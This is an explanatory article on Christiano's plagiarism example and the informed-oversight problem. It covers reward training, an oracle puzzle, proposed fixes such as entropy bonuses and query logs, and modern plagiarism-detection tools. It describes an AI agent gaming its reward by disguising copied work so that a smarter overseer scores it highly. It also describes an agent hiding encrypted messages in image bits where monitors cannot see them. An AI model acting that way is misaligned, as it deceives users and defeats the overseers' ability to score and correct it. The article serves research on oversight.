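# The plagiarism example: why an overseer smarter than an AI agent can still reward it wrongly

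## What is the plagiarism example?

The plagiarism example is a thought experiment in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their users want. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, published it on 1 March 2016. In it, an AI system earns a reward for writing original criticism but learns to copy an obscure source instead. A judge more capable than the system finds the writing good and rewards it, because nothing in the text shows that it was copied. Christiano used the example to introduce the problem of scoring an AI system correctly when it may know things about its own work that the judge does not, which he named informed oversight.

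The setting is deliberately simple. It has drawn attention because it goes against the natural expectation that a judge more capable than the system should be able to mark its work.

### Training by reward

In reinforcement learning, an AI system, the agent, produces an output, and a person or program, the overseer, rates how good it is with a number called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent's internal parameters to make high-scoring kinds of output more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. The algorithm has no access to the purpose behind the scores. After many rounds, the agent does whatever has tended to score well.

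For some tasks, a short program can compute the score. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the examples of counting the points in a game of Go and checking whether a list of numbers is in order. Most real tasks can't be scored this way, so a person has to judge them. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how this usually works for chatbots. People say which answers they prefer, a second model learns to predict those preferences, and those predictions serve as the chatbot's reward in training. Lambert calls this reward a proxy at best and warns that training can optimize for it too strongly.

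In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) trained an agent, the small open model Qwen3.5-9B, to write short stories. It wrote five stories for each prompt. The overseer, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger model, scored every story against a written rubric that adds points for six qualities, such as character depth, and subtracts points for ten faults, such as stilted dialogue. The algorithm reinforced the stories that scored above the average of the five. A complete run cost just under $500, including about $60 for the overseer's scoring.

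The researchers had to adjust the scoring along the way. Very short stories scored too high because they gave the judge fewer sentences to fault, so the researchers scaled the reward by length. Models trained towards the positive qualities drifted into purple prose, so they added a penalty for overwrought language. Nobody had wanted either result, but the scoring had rewarded both. The researchers were able to correct these faults because they were visible in the text. None of the sixteen items in the rubric is about copying an earlier work. The closest is a penalty for predictability, which covers formulaic and recycled plots.

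### Christiano's game

Christiano reduced this arrangement to a single exchange. The agent, A, receives a task x and produces an output y = A(x). The overseer, B, looks at the task and the output and returns a score B(x, y) between 0 and 1, which is the agent's whole reward. The agent takes no further actions, and the overseer does not have to wait years to see the results.

A second quantity stands behind the score. The true value U(x, y) is how good the output really is by the standard of the user, the person who wants the work done. No one in the game can simply read U off. The overseer estimates it, and the estimate becomes the reward. Two averages over the range of tasks therefore matter:

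- E[B(x, A(x))], the expected score, which training pushes up;
- E[U(x, A(x))], the expected true value, which the user cares about.

If B's estimates are accurate for every output the agent might produce, the two averages rise together and training gives the user what they want. But if B overrates some class of outputs that the agent can produce, training moves the agent towards that class, and the expected score can rise while the true value stays the same or falls.

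Christiano assumes a nearly ideal overseer. The overseer is aligned with the user, so it has no aims of its own that could affect how it scores the agent. The user wants U maximised, so a high U is what the user was after. The overseer is also strictly more powerful and better informed than any policy the agent can learn, where a policy is the rule that determines the agent's output for each task. The agent therefore never overtakes the overseer, however long it trains.

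Real projects don't meet these conditions. Human raters make mistakes and disagree with one another, and much of the worry about advanced AI is about systems more capable than the people who are supposed to check them. Christiano set these problems aside, so if the scoring still goes wrong in his game, the cause can't be bad faith, a badly chosen target or a weak overseer.

### The copied essay

In the example, an agent is asked to write a novel piece of critical analysis. It has learned what good criticism looks like by training on a large database of existing critical analyses. The user wants an essay that is both good and new, so U is high only if the essay is both.

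The overseer, B, can easily judge whether the essay's argument holds together, whether its interpretation is perceptive and whether its prose is clear. By assumption, B has better judgement in these matters than A. Originality is harder for B to judge, because it depends on how the essay relates to everything that critics have already written, and B sees only the task and the essay. An agent with a large database can rework a strong but little-known analysis and hand it in. B then gives the essay a high score for its quality, even though it is worth far less by the user's standard.

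Copying word for word would be the crude way to do this. Christiano lists several disguises, each of which leaves less of the original showing:

- replacing words with synonyms;
- changing the structure of the sentences;
- changing the high-level structure of the piece;
- taking over only the ideas.

Suppose a forgotten essay argues that the detective in a novel has known the culprit since the second chapter, and supports the claim with a handful of passages. An agent copying the essay could replace words with synonyms and leave every sentence in place. It could also rewrite the sentences but keep the paragraphs in the same order. It could go further and rebuild the outline, perhaps starting with the last passage and working backwards. In the most extreme case, the two essays share only the claim about the detective, and even a reader who knew both might be unsure whether the similarity came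 from theft, influence or coincidence.

The example does not require the agent to intend deception or B to be careless. Copying is one of many policies that training might arrive at, and it scores well in the game. B may be able to write a better essay on the same novel than either the agent or the forgotten critic and still not know which older text, if any, the agent drew on, whereas the agent may have worked directly from that text.

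### The copied novel

A second version appeared the same year in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues. The paper lists informed oversight as one of eight topics in a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI alignment. In its example, an agent trains on a corpus of human novels and has to write original ones. Even if the agent is quite a bit less intelligent than a human by many measures, the human may still have trouble evaluating its novels. The agent could plagiarise a novel and disguise the text with a simple rewriting scheme. The source would then be hard to find with a text search, although a person who compared the two books side by side would easily notice the copying.

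This version is cleaner than Christiano's because the plagiarism is disguised differently. A reader who has both texts may still be unsure what to call a borrowed idea, but would have no doubt about the reworded novel. The only difficulty is finding the source, since the human in the story reads well but doesn't have that particular book. However, the novel is probably easier to deal with in practice, because a better search tool could catch light rewording long before it could catch a borrowed idea.

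Taylor and colleagues credit Christiano with the general lesson that an overseer cannot rely on being smarter than the system, because some bad actions are "easier to execute than they are to detect". They treat plagiarism as one example of a wider problem, which is that a system can depart from the intended behaviour in many hard-to-detect ways, at least some of them harmful. They also describe Christiano's suggestion that the agent should submit its story with a report, such as a list of the works it copied from.

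Jessica Taylor, the lead author, retold the example for a general audience in a 2016 conference talk, published as MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. In the talk, a human rewards a system for its stories. A system much smarter than the human might manipulate or coerce the human into giving a bad story a high score. A less intelligent one might plagiarize, which can be easier than detecting plagiarism because detection often requires searching a larger pool of texts. Taylor adds that the stories stand in for real tasks, such as generating plans for curing cancers. A plagiarized story does little damage, but an overseer who cannot properly evaluate a medical plan has a more serious problem, even if the plan's hidden fault is something other than copying.

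### Why the case mattered

Christiano's example raised a problem for his own research programme. He had earlier proposed approval-directed agents, which choose whichever action their overseer would rate most highly after long consideration. The usual alternative is to give a system a goal and let it find the means, but if the system is powerful, a small error in the goal can do great harm. An approval-directed agent is easier to correct, because an overseer who sees it go wrong can rate the next such action lower. The overseer would not have to foresee the entire future, and might only have to stay somewhat ahead of the agent.

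As Taylor and colleagues explain, that hope assumes that a smarter party, given time to deliberate, can adequately oversee a simpler one. In the plagiarism example, the smarter party fails to do so. *Informed oversight*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explains mathematics and AI alignment, therefore calls the problem a serious obstacle to approval-directed agents and to other approaches based on reinforcement learning.

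An unaided human would not stay ahead of an improving agent for ever, so Christiano proposed iterated amplification to keep the overseer ahead. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) builds the overseer out of a human and several copies of the current agent. The human breaks a hard question into easier ones, passes these to the copies and combines their answers. In OpenAI's example, a person could split the problem of defending a computer network into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and how the two might interact. The agent then learns to produce the team's answers on its own, copies of the improved agent form the next team with the human, and the cycle repeats. At first the agent answers at random and the human does all the useful work, but later the human mostly coordinates. If all goes well, the team is always "modestly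 smarter" than the agent working alone.

Christiano and colleagues tested the scheme on five small algorithmic problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, with a hand-written program in the human's place. The agent learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. We can learn little from these experiments about the oversight problem in the plagiarism example, because the agent learned by predicting the team's answers and no one had to score an essay. But the researchers suspected that in many important applications, the team's judgements would instead supply a reward for the agent to maximise. An agent trained that way is in the same position as the one in Christiano's game. Even if its overseer is smarter than it is, as the scheme promises, a well-disguised copy can still earn full marks.

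In a note he later added to the 2016 post, Christiano wrote that by the end of that year the problem no longer seemed the most serious of the obstacles he saw. He didn't resolve there how an overseer should score the copied essay.

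## Why does a smarter overseer seem enough, and where does the reasoning fail?

In February 2016, a few weeks before the plagiarism example, Christiano published a post called *Adequate oversight* that gave a mathematical reason to hope a more capable overseer would be enough. The argument uses Bayesian probability, in which a reasoner holds each claim with some degree of belief and updates it as evidence comes in. The mathematics is sound, but it rests on an assumption that can stop being true once the agent starts work on its essay.

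### The argument from better evidence

Suppose the agent has drafted an essay on a detective novel. Its interpretation depends on the last chapter, which the overseer has read and the agent has not. The agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the chapter supports the interpretation, in which case the overseer will find the draft worth 0.9. Otherwise the chapter contradicts it, and the overseer will find the draft worth 0.2. The agent's expected score is therefore

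0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

The agent should also expect the draft's true value to be 0.69. The overseer has all of the agent's evidence plus the last chapter, so the agent has no reason to think that either 0.9 or 0.2 is too high or too low. If the agent expected the draft to be worth 0.8, it would have to expect the overseer to underrate it, which would be justified only if the agent knew something the overseer had missed.

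To put this generally, let E_A stand for the agent's expectation, given everything it knows when it submits the draft, and E_B for the overseer's expectation when it scores the draft. The overseer reports its best estimate of the true value, so B(x, y) = E_B[U(x, y)]. The overseer's evidence refines the agent's if it includes everything the agent has to go on, and possibly more. In that case

E_A[B(x, y)] = E_A[E_B[U(x, y)]] = E_A[U(x, y)].

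The first equality only restates how the overseer scores. The second is the law of total expectation, a standard theorem. A reasoner's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates it might hold after seeing more evidence, weighted by their probabilities. For example, someone who expects next week's medical test to make them more worried should be more worried today.

The equality holds for every draft the agent could submit, so ranking drafts by expected score gives the same order as ranking them by expected true value. Suppose the agent also has a duller draft, which makes no claim about the last chapter and is certain to be worth 0.65. An agent that maximizes expected score will submit the first draft, because 0.69 is more than 0.65. A user who knew only what the agent knew would make the same choice. In three cases out of ten, the chapter contradicts the essay and the user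 gets something worth 0.2, but the agent has still made what Christiano regards as a good-faith effort, since it did as well for the user as its knowledge allowed.

Even an agent that cares only about the number it receives, and not about the user or good criticism, will behave as if it wanted U to be high.

A version of the argument on Arbital needs a slightly weaker assumption. *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls one party's estimates efficient relative to a second party if the second party can't predict which way they will be wrong. An efficient overseer can make mistakes, even large ones, as long as the agent can't tell beforehand whether a given draft will score too high or too low. According to Arbital, if the score is an efficient estimate of the true value relative to the agent, then from the agent's point of view maximising the score is the same as maximising the true value.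 The overseer might even lack some of the agent's evidence, provided that this evidence doesn't help the agent foresee the overseer's errors.

The theorem also assumes that the agent and the overseer start from the same prior, meaning the degrees of belief that a reasoner has before any evidence comes in. If their priors differ, the agent's expected score becomes

E_A[B(x, y)] = Σ P_A(e) × E_B[U(x, y) | e],

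where the sum runs over everything, e, that the overseer might find. The agent supplies the probability of each finding, and the overseer supplies the value of the draft given that finding. Christiano calls this mixture a hybrid prior.

For example, suppose the agent thinks a draft supported by the last chapter would be worth only 0.6, while the overseer still thinks 0.9. The agent then expects the draft to be worth 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48, so it would rather submit the dull draft at 0.65. But the first draft's expected score is still 0.69, so an agent that maximizes its expected score submits that one. It defers to the overseer about what makes criticism good, but relies on its own forecast of what the overseer will find. This is mostly good for the user, since we assume the overseer is the better judge. An agent with badly mistaken forecasts will submit poor drafts, but more training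 can reduce this failure of ability.

### What the agent learns by writing

The overseer's evidence has to refine the agent's at the moment the agent submits its work, after the agent has done some thinking of its own. Suppose the overseer has the agent's entire database, including the forgotten essay, and many more books. As far as documents go, its evidence refines the agent's. The agent then picks out the forgotten essay, reworks it and submits the result. It has received no new documents, but it now knows that the draft is a reworking of that essay, and the overseer does not.

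Whether a draft copies an essay the overseer already has is a logical fact, one that a reasoner learns by computing rather than observing. *Logical Induction* (2016), a paper on how to reason about such facts, separates uncertainty about them from uncertainty about empirical facts. Whether it rained in Leeds yesterday is an empirical fact, which nobody can settle by thinking harder. The thousandth digit of the square root of two is a logical fact. Anyone with enough patience can work it out from what they already know, but they may be unsure of it until they do. Similarly, an overseer that has both essays would discover the copying if it compared them, but it has to make that comparison, and there are many other texts it could compare the draft with.

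Ordinary probability theory cannot describe an overseer in this position. As *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains, reasoners whose beliefs obey the theory and respect basic logical constraints cannot be uncertain about logical facts. If a claim follows from the evidence, they must immediately assign it a probability of 1. An ideal Bayesian overseer with the whole database would therefore recognise a disguised copy immediately, and Christiano's argument works for that overseer. A real overseer, however intelligent, needs time to make each comparison, and it can have the forgotten essay for years without connecting it to the draft it is judging.

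The smarter overseer has reached far more conclusions than the agent, but refinement requires it to have every one of the agent's conclusions. A single missing conclusion is enough to break the equality if it affects the value of the draft. Arbital attributes the failure to thoughts that the agent has, and the overseer lacks, while the agent is selecting its output.

Its example is a Sudoku puzzle with many solutions. The agent solves the whole puzzle but hands in only part of the grid, and the user wants that part to belong to some complete solution. The overseer is better at Sudoku and can produce complete solutions of its own, but most of them won't match the agent's numbers, so they don't show whether the agent's part can be completed. The agent knows it can, because it solved the whole puzzle. The hidden fact here is in the agent's favor, but the overseer still can't give the right score.

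A better theory of logical uncertainty would help describe the overseer's position. *Logical Induction* proposes one that treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and a slow process of deduction settles which statements are true. The reasoner meets the paper's standard if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited sum. Such a reasoner learns to give high probabilities to many statements long before deduction proves them.

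A theory like this can make sense of an overseer that has both texts and is 95% confident that the draft is original. That confidence may be entirely reasonable if the overseer has not yet found the source. But the agent used the source, so it is certain that the draft is a copy. It can predict that the overseer's estimate will be too high, so the estimate is no longer efficient relative to the agent.

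### The agent chooses what the overseer sees

The overseer would nearly always know more than the agent about a draft picked at random. But the agent produces the draft it submits through its own computations, so it tends to submit drafts it knows unusually well. Christiano calls this a selection effect. Similarly, a doctoral student may know more about their thesis than any of the examiners, despite knowing far less about the field.

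The effect does some harm even when the agent's extra knowledge is innocent. The agent may have good reasons to believe an essay is excellent that the overseer won't discover. The essay's expected score is then lower than its expected value, so the agent is better off submitting a weaker essay whose merits are obvious. The user loses a good essay, as in the Sudoku puzzle, where the agent gains nothing from doing the work properly.

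The problem is worse when the agent finds a draft that will score highly but has little value. Imagine 1,000 possible drafts, of which 999 are original and correctly scored by the overseer at 0.7. The other reworks an essay by a gifted critic. The overseer gives it 0.9, but it is worth only 0.1 to the user. The average score is 0.7002 and the average true value is 0.6994, so the overseer's average error is less than 0.001. An agent that maximizes its score will still submit the one draft on which the overseer is wrong by 0.8.

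Checks on the overseer could easily miss this. If the user picked 100 of the 1,000 drafts at random and had them assessed by experts who knew where each one came from, the sample would not include the copy nine times out of ten. The overseer would then appear perfectly accurate because it had judged every draft in the sample correctly. But accuracy on typical drafts is of little use when training rewards the agent for finding an atypical one.

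### A puzzle with an oracle

In the post that introduced the plagiarism example, Christiano also gave a toy model in which we can count exactly how much work each party does. It uses an oracle, which in computer science means a black box that returns an answer to any string of bits. Nobody can predict an answer without querying the oracle, so the number of queries is a fair measure of effort. Both parties can use the same oracle, and O(s) is its answer to the string s.

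With a task x of 10 bits and an output y of 100 bits, the game goes like this:

1. The agent receives x, which is one of 1,024 possible strings.
2. It has to return a string y that passes a test: the oracle's answer O(y) must begin with x.
3. The user also wants y to be free of one particular shortcut. A string counts as bad if it equals O(zxx) for some z, where zxx means any 80 bits followed by x written twice.
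4. The oracle has a built-in regularity, so that every string produced by the shortcut passes the test. Otherwise its answers are random.

An honest agent tries strings until one works. Each string has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing, so the search takes about 1,024 queries on average. A cheating agent makes up any z, asks the oracle about zxx and hands in the answer. This takes one query, and its string is sure to pass.

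The overseer can also run the test with one query, but both agents' strings pass. To show that a string came from the shortcut, the overseer has to find the right z. The oracle's answers look random, so y gives no hint, and the overseer can only try the 2^80 possible values of z one after another.

| Task | Queries needed |
|---|---|
| Find a passing string honestly | about 1,024 |
| Produce a passing string by the shortcut | 1 |
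| Check that a string passes | 1 |
| Find the z behind a cheat by brute force | up to 2^80, or about 1.2 × 10^24 |

An overseer with a million queries for every task could solve the honest version of the problem nearly a thousand times over, so it is far more capable than an agent that has to struggle through one search. Yet its chance of finding z is below one in a quintillion. Ordinary amounts of extra time wouldn't help, because trying every z would take about 38 million years even at a billion queries a second. Taylor and colleagues similarly distinguish informed oversight from scalable oversight, by which they mean the problem of supervising AI systems when human feedback is expensive. In informed oversight, the overseer may lack what it needs even when feedback is cheap.

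The model also isolates the selection effect. Of the 2^100 possible outputs, about one in 1,024 passes the test, or about 2^90 strings. The shortcut can produce at most 2^80 of these, so at most about one passing string in a thousand is a cheat. An overseer that relied on these proportions would give any passing string about a 99.9% chance of being good.

The overseer's 99.9% figure is right for an honest agent, which will unknowingly submit a bad string about once in a thousand tasks, much as a critic might independently repeat a forgotten argument. But a cheating agent submits a bad string every time, so the figure is always wrong for it. The overseer can't correct for this by looking at y more closely. If it lowers its scores for passing strings out of suspicion, it has to lower them all equally, including those that an honest agent spent a thousand queries finding.

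In the plagiarism example, z corresponds to the forgotten essay, the shortcut to the reworking, and the test to the overseer's judgement of quality. The puzzle is harder than the plagiarism case in that a string from the oracle does not resemble the z that produced it, while a reworked essay usually keeps some trace of its source and a library holds far fewer than 2^80 books.

### Two attempts to penalise the shortcut

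Making the agent vary its answers might seem enough, because bad strings are so rare among those that pass. Taylor explored this idea in *Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective*. The agent receives its usual reward plus a bonus for entropy, a measure in bits of how unpredictable its choices are. In the puzzle, an agent that chose at random, with equal probability, from all the passing strings would have 90 bits of entropy. One that always used the shortcut, with a random z each time, could have at most 80, so the honest agent would earn the larger bonus.

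Christiano replied that someone has to measure the entropy during training. One way is to train a second model to estimate how likely the agent is to produce each string. But this second model, like the overseer, can't distinguish bad strings from good ones, so it can't detect that ten bits are missing. The agent might produce O(zxx) with a random z and receive the full bonus.

The same exchange raised a second problem, which even perfect measurement would not solve. Bad outputs are rare in the puzzle only because Christiano set it up that way. A good plan may have to satisfy so many constraints that few versions of it exist, while a plan with one subtle bug can vary freely in all its other steps. In that case, most plans that look good are bad, and an agent rewarded for variety would mostly produce bad ones.

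In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, William Saunders instead proposed punishing cheating in inverse proportion to the chance of catching it. With these numbers, the penalty would be about 10^24 times the size of an ordinary reward.

### What a list of queries would change

The overseer would not need such drastic measures if it had a list of the agent's queries, which would include the string zxx. It could query the oracle with that string, see that the answer is y, and give the cheat a score of zero. This would replace a search of up to 1.2 × 10^24 queries with a single query, without making the overseer any more capable.

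It is harder to prove that an agent was honest than to prove that it cheated. According to a reply published with Arbital's entry on informed oversight, some puzzles of this kind allow a short proof that an output is bad but no short proof that it is good. In Christiano's puzzle, a single string, z, is enough to prove the output bad, but to prove that no z leads to y, the agent would have to go through all 2^80 possibilities. The best it can offer is a complete list of its own queries, which would show that it never tried the shortcut. The list has to be complete because a cheating agent could hide the shortcut by leaving out one line.

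The overseer may be able to get the list without asking the agent. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) considers how a weak overseer can check a powerful AI model's work with far fewer oracle queries than the overseer would need to do the work itself. The paper starts from the observation that the overseer controls the model's execution, unlike in the classic cryptographic theory of checking computations, where an outside party does the computing. In Christiano's puzzle, an overseer with that control could record each query as the agent made it.

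The paper also mentions protocols that give guarantees only for robust computations, meaning those whose results stay the same if a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. Christiano's puzzle is far from robust, because whether y is good or bad can depend on the oracle's answer to one string out of 2^80. Plagiarism is somewhat similar, since a single book among millions can decide whether an essay is original.

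### How well informed is well informed enough?

Christiano allowed that in practice a powerful overseer may well be able to manage a weak agent. This is plausible because real work usually gives the overseer some clues, while the puzzle gives it none. An overseer much stronger than the agent might also be able to check each way the agent could have written the essay, including copying. But iterated amplification is only expected to produce an overseer modestly smarter than the agent, so it was important for Christiano's programme to establish exactly what the overseer needs.

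He later proposed an answer in *Towards formalizing universality*, which replaces refinement with a condition suited to reasoners who draw different conclusions from the same data. No overseer could meet the natural standard for being better informed, which is having more accurate beliefs on every question, because even true information can make some beliefs less accurate. For example, an overseer that correctly learns that the agent's database contains another essay on the same novel may become more suspicious of a draft that is original.

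Christiano's definition relies instead on whom an onlooker would trust. Let E, without a subscript, be the onlooker's expectation, where the onlooker might be the people who built the system. The overseer's beliefs dominate the agent's if, for every bounded quantity X,

E[X | Φ] = E[E_B[X] | Φ],

where Φ is any suitably simple piece of information about what the overseer and the agent believe. In other words, whatever the onlooker learns about the two sets of beliefs, its best guess at X is the estimate it expects the overseer to have.

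Suppose the onlooker hears that the overseer puts the chance of plagiarism at 2% and the agent puts it at 99%. If the overseer dominates the agent, the onlooker should still go with 2%. But in the case of the forgotten essay, any sensible onlooker would believe the agent, because its estimate presumably comes from having worked with the source. The overseer therefore does not dominate the agent, even if its literary judgement is much better.

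If an overseer does pass, a modified version of the original argument works. Suppose the agent submits draft y₁ because the overseer will score it higher than y₂. The overseer then expects U to be higher for y₁. The onlooker trusts the overseer's estimate of the difference in U between the drafts, even after hearing what the agent believes, so it also expects y₁ to be better.

To apply the definition, we have to decide what the agent believes, and an AI system may never state its beliefs. Christiano deliberately sets a low bar for what counts as a belief. He suggests, among other things, looking at how a system's behaviour depends on the facts. If a program returns 1 for 113,327 and would have returned 0 had that number been composite, we can say the program knows that it is prime. Similarly, if the agent's essay would have made a different argument had the forgotten essay made a different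 argument, we can say the agent knows its source, even if nothing in the agent resembles the thought that it is plagiarising. Christiano admits that he has no precise rule for which ways of assigning beliefs are reasonable, and he regards this as the most informal part of the definition.

No fixed overseer could dominate every possible agent, because there is no limit to how sophisticated an agent's beliefs can be. The overseer therefore has to become more powerful as the agent does, and Christiano hopes that it need only be slightly more powerful than the agent. In the practical version of his proposal, the overseer can also use the agent's computation as a hint, for example by inspecting a neural network's internal activity during training. This hint would serve the same purpose as the list of queries in the oracle puzzle.

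Christiano acknowledged that the definition depends on the onlooker's trust, which could be misplaced. The engineers who built both systems might judge that the overseer dominates the agent, and the overseer could still miss a copied essay. He considered the definition good enough for his purposes, because a scheme that meets it would at least remove the known reason for expecting trouble. His candidates for such an overseer included large teams of humans, like those that amplification builds, and debates between AI systems with a human judge. He thought none of them was likely to meet the condition without some additional mechanism.

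## Why is copying easier to do than to detect?

The agent in the plagiarism example knows its source, while the overseer might search for years without finding it. The reason lies in what the words "plagiarised" and "original" mean. If L is the library of everything written so far, and s is any one text in it, then:

- "y is plagiarised" means that y copies at least one s in L;
- "y is original" means that y copies no s in L.

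One source text is enough to prove plagiarism, just as one string was enough to expose a cheat in the oracle puzzle. Computer scientists call this kind of evidence a witness. It may be very hard to find, but it is short and easy to check. No such witness exists to prove that a draft is original. A reader who compares the draft with a million earlier texts and finds no match has ruled out only those texts, and the draft could still be copied from one they haven't checked.

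### Who holds the evidence

A copying agent has the witness, its source, from the start but scores higher by withholding it. In the earlier example of 1,000 drafts, the reworked essay scored 0.9 but was worth only 0.1 to the user, so revealing the source would lower the agent's score by 0.8. An honest agent would gain from proving that its essay is original, but it has no short proof to offer. Both agents therefore submit an essay without a source, and the overseer learns nothing from the omission. A reply published with Arbital's entry on informed oversight describes the problem as how to elicit the arguments against a piece of work.

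Taylor and colleagues give a more extreme example of the same asymmetry. A system produces pictures of cats and may hide encrypted messages in the lowest-order bits of each image, which look random even without a message. Only the recipient's private key can reveal a message, so an overseer without the key has no effective way to tell which pictures contain one, even if it is smarter than the system. As Arbital points out, the overseer has to give all the pictures the same score, as it did with the passing strings in the oracle puzzle.

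Detecting plagiarism is less hopeless, because the copied source is in a library that the overseer may be able to search. Detection then depends on how much work the search takes and how often it finds the source.

### The cost of searching the library

To plagiarize, the agent has to read only one document, but the overseer may have to compare the draft with every document in the library. If the library holds 100 million documents and each careful comparison takes one minute, a full check takes about 190 years of nonstop work. The overseer would find the source of a copied draft after 95 years on average, but would always need the full 190 to rule out copying in an original one.

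A more intelligent overseer might compare texts faster, but even at a thousand times the speed, the full check would take 69 days. That is far too long when training needs a score for every draft. An AI overseer could make many comparisons at once, but at a hundredth of a cent each, checking one essay would cost $10,000. Rajendhran and colleagues spent about $60 on all the scoring in their story-writing run.

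The comparisons would also have to be extremely accurate. If the overseer wrongly saw copying in one comparison out of a million, checking an original essay against the whole library would produce about 100 false alarms.

In practice, the overseer would ask a search tool for the 100 documents most similar to the draft. Comparing the draft with these takes an hour and 40 minutes, but the overseer can now catch only what the tool retrieves. The detection rate, d, which is the probability that the overseer catches a copied work, becomes

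d = r × c,

where r is the probability that the tool retrieves the source, and c is the probability that the overseer recognises it once retrieved. A perfect judge of similarity has c = 1, and its detection rate is still no higher than r.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 essays are copies, the tool retrieves 78% of the sources, and the overseer recognises every source it sees. The overseer catches 78 copies and passes 922 essays, of which 22 are copies. With a tool that retrieves 96% of the sources, it passes 904 essays, of which four are copies. An unsuccessful search is therefore good evidence of originality if the tool is good, but this depends on the copies being typical. An agent whose copies happen to come from sources the tool misses will pass every time.

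A more intelligent overseer is better at recognising a borrowed argument under a heavy disguise. It can also be better at finding the source, because it writes better queries and builds better search tools. But nobody can work out from a detective novel alone which critics have written about it. An overseer might arrive at an argument about the novel's second chapter by itself and still not know that somebody published it decades ago.

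### Matching words

Search tools avoid most of the 190 years by reading the library in advance and building an index that every later search can use. An index has to sort texts by some feature, and each of Christiano's disguises removes some of the features it could use.

The easiest feature to index is exact wording. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, describe a standard method called Winnowing, which the plagiarism checker MOSS uses. With their settings, it works as follows:

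1. Strip the document of spacing, comments and other inessential detail.
2. Cut what remains into overlapping strings of five characters.
3. Convert each string into a number with a fixed rule, called a hash function.
4. Look at the numbers four at a time, moving along by one, and keep the smallest of each four. These are the document's fingerprints.

Any run of eight characters contains four of the overlapping strings, so two documents that share such a run must share a fingerprint. The tool looks up the draft's fingerprints in an index, ignores the most common ones, and ranks documents by how many of the remaining ones they share with the draft.

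Other tools index whole phrases. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches all 3.2 billion documents used to train OLMo, an open language model. They contain 4.6 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The index sorts every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it, so the tool can look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. It then shows the user the documents that contain the longest and most unusual matches.

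For 98 of the model's answers, which averaged 458 tokens, the tool took about 4.5 seconds per search. Checking the same documents at a minute each would have taken about 6,000 years. When the model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, the tool found the story's phrase "I'm going on an adventure" in a piece of hobbit fan fiction.

However, OLMoTrace finds only verbatim matches, so replacing one word in every few breaks up the long matches. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) presents a search that tolerates such replacements. It represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar words getting similar lists. Given the query "olympics gold medal", it collects words in the library similar to "olympics", extends each with words similar to "gold", discards any combination that never occurs in the library, and repeats this for "medal". Discarding these combinations early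 keeps the number of candidates manageable. The search also allows for added and dropped words.

Yoneda and colleagues' search tool used a 21.6-terabyte index to search 1.4 trillion tokens, and at least 95% of searches took under 0.3 seconds. They also used the tool to look for test questions that had leaked into training data, and found cases that exact search had missed.

A tool like SoftMatcha 2 makes Taylor and colleagues' example of a copied novel much less troubling, because replacing words with synonyms no longer reliably defeats a text search. But the tool still needs the words to be in roughly the same order, so an agent can avoid a match by restructuring its sentences.

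### Matching paraphrases

When a copier has changed both the words and their order, a detection tool needs something else to compare, usually an embedding. An embedding is a list of several hundred or more numbers that a neural network computes from a whole passage. The network learns to give similar lists to passages with similar meanings, so the tool can search for stored passages whose lists are closest to the draft's.

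PAN, a long-running series of shared tasks in which research teams test their software on the same data, has tested the detection of plagiarism by AI. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025* (Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 78,038 pairs of scientific papers. In about 70% of the pairs, a language model had paraphrased paragraphs from one paper and inserted them into the other. The software received both papers and had to match the copied paragraphs with their originals, so it didn't have to search for the source.

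The strongest entry, an embedding model that the organisers ran themselves, found about 80% of the copied text, but only about half of what it flagged was copied. A word-overlap method from 2012 found less than 10%. Almost every system did better when the language model was told only to paraphrase than when it was also told to keep as little of the original wording as possible.

The organisers then ran the systems on an older PAN dataset, in which some copied passages are a sentence or less. One team's system found 3% of the copied text, down from 57% on the new data. The 2012 method did much better on the older data than on the new, finding 35% of the copied text with hardly any false alarms. A detector that works well against one disguise may therefore fail against another, even an older and cruder one.

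In 2026 the organisers of the PAN plagiarism detection task asked teams to find the sources of copied text instead of giving them the sources. *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) explains that language models now paraphrase so thoroughly that marking the exact boundaries of a copied passage has become less meaningful, and retrieving the source matters more. In *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026*, Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues (2026) had four language models write new papers by merging two, three or four existing ones, starting with two and adding any others one at a time. Six teams tried to find the sources of 200 such papers among 100,000 articles.

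| Method | Share of sources in the top 10 results | Share in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Best team: words and embeddings, one sentence at a time | 85.4% | 96.3% |
| Shared words, with rare words counting for more | 57.7% | 78.2% |
| Embedding of the whole paper | 44.5% | 72.6% |
| Shared numbers only | 17.0% | 22.0% |

The best team searched with each sentence separately and combined the results. Single sentences worked better than longer passages, probably because each sentence points more clearly to one source. Counting shared words worked better than embedding the whole paper. The organisers attribute this to the technical terms in physics and computer science that survive heavy paraphrasing. Counting shared words would help less with the essay on the detective novel, because the detective's name and the famous passages also survive paraphrasing but appear in all the other essays on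 the same book.

An overseer with 100 minutes to spare could make good use of a 96% retrieval rate, but the organisers had deliberately selected papers with recoverable traces of their sources. Two language models scored each candidate partly on how many searchable clues it contained, and a third chose the final 200. The library was also a thousand times smaller than one of 100 million documents, so far fewer similar papers could crowd out the right one.

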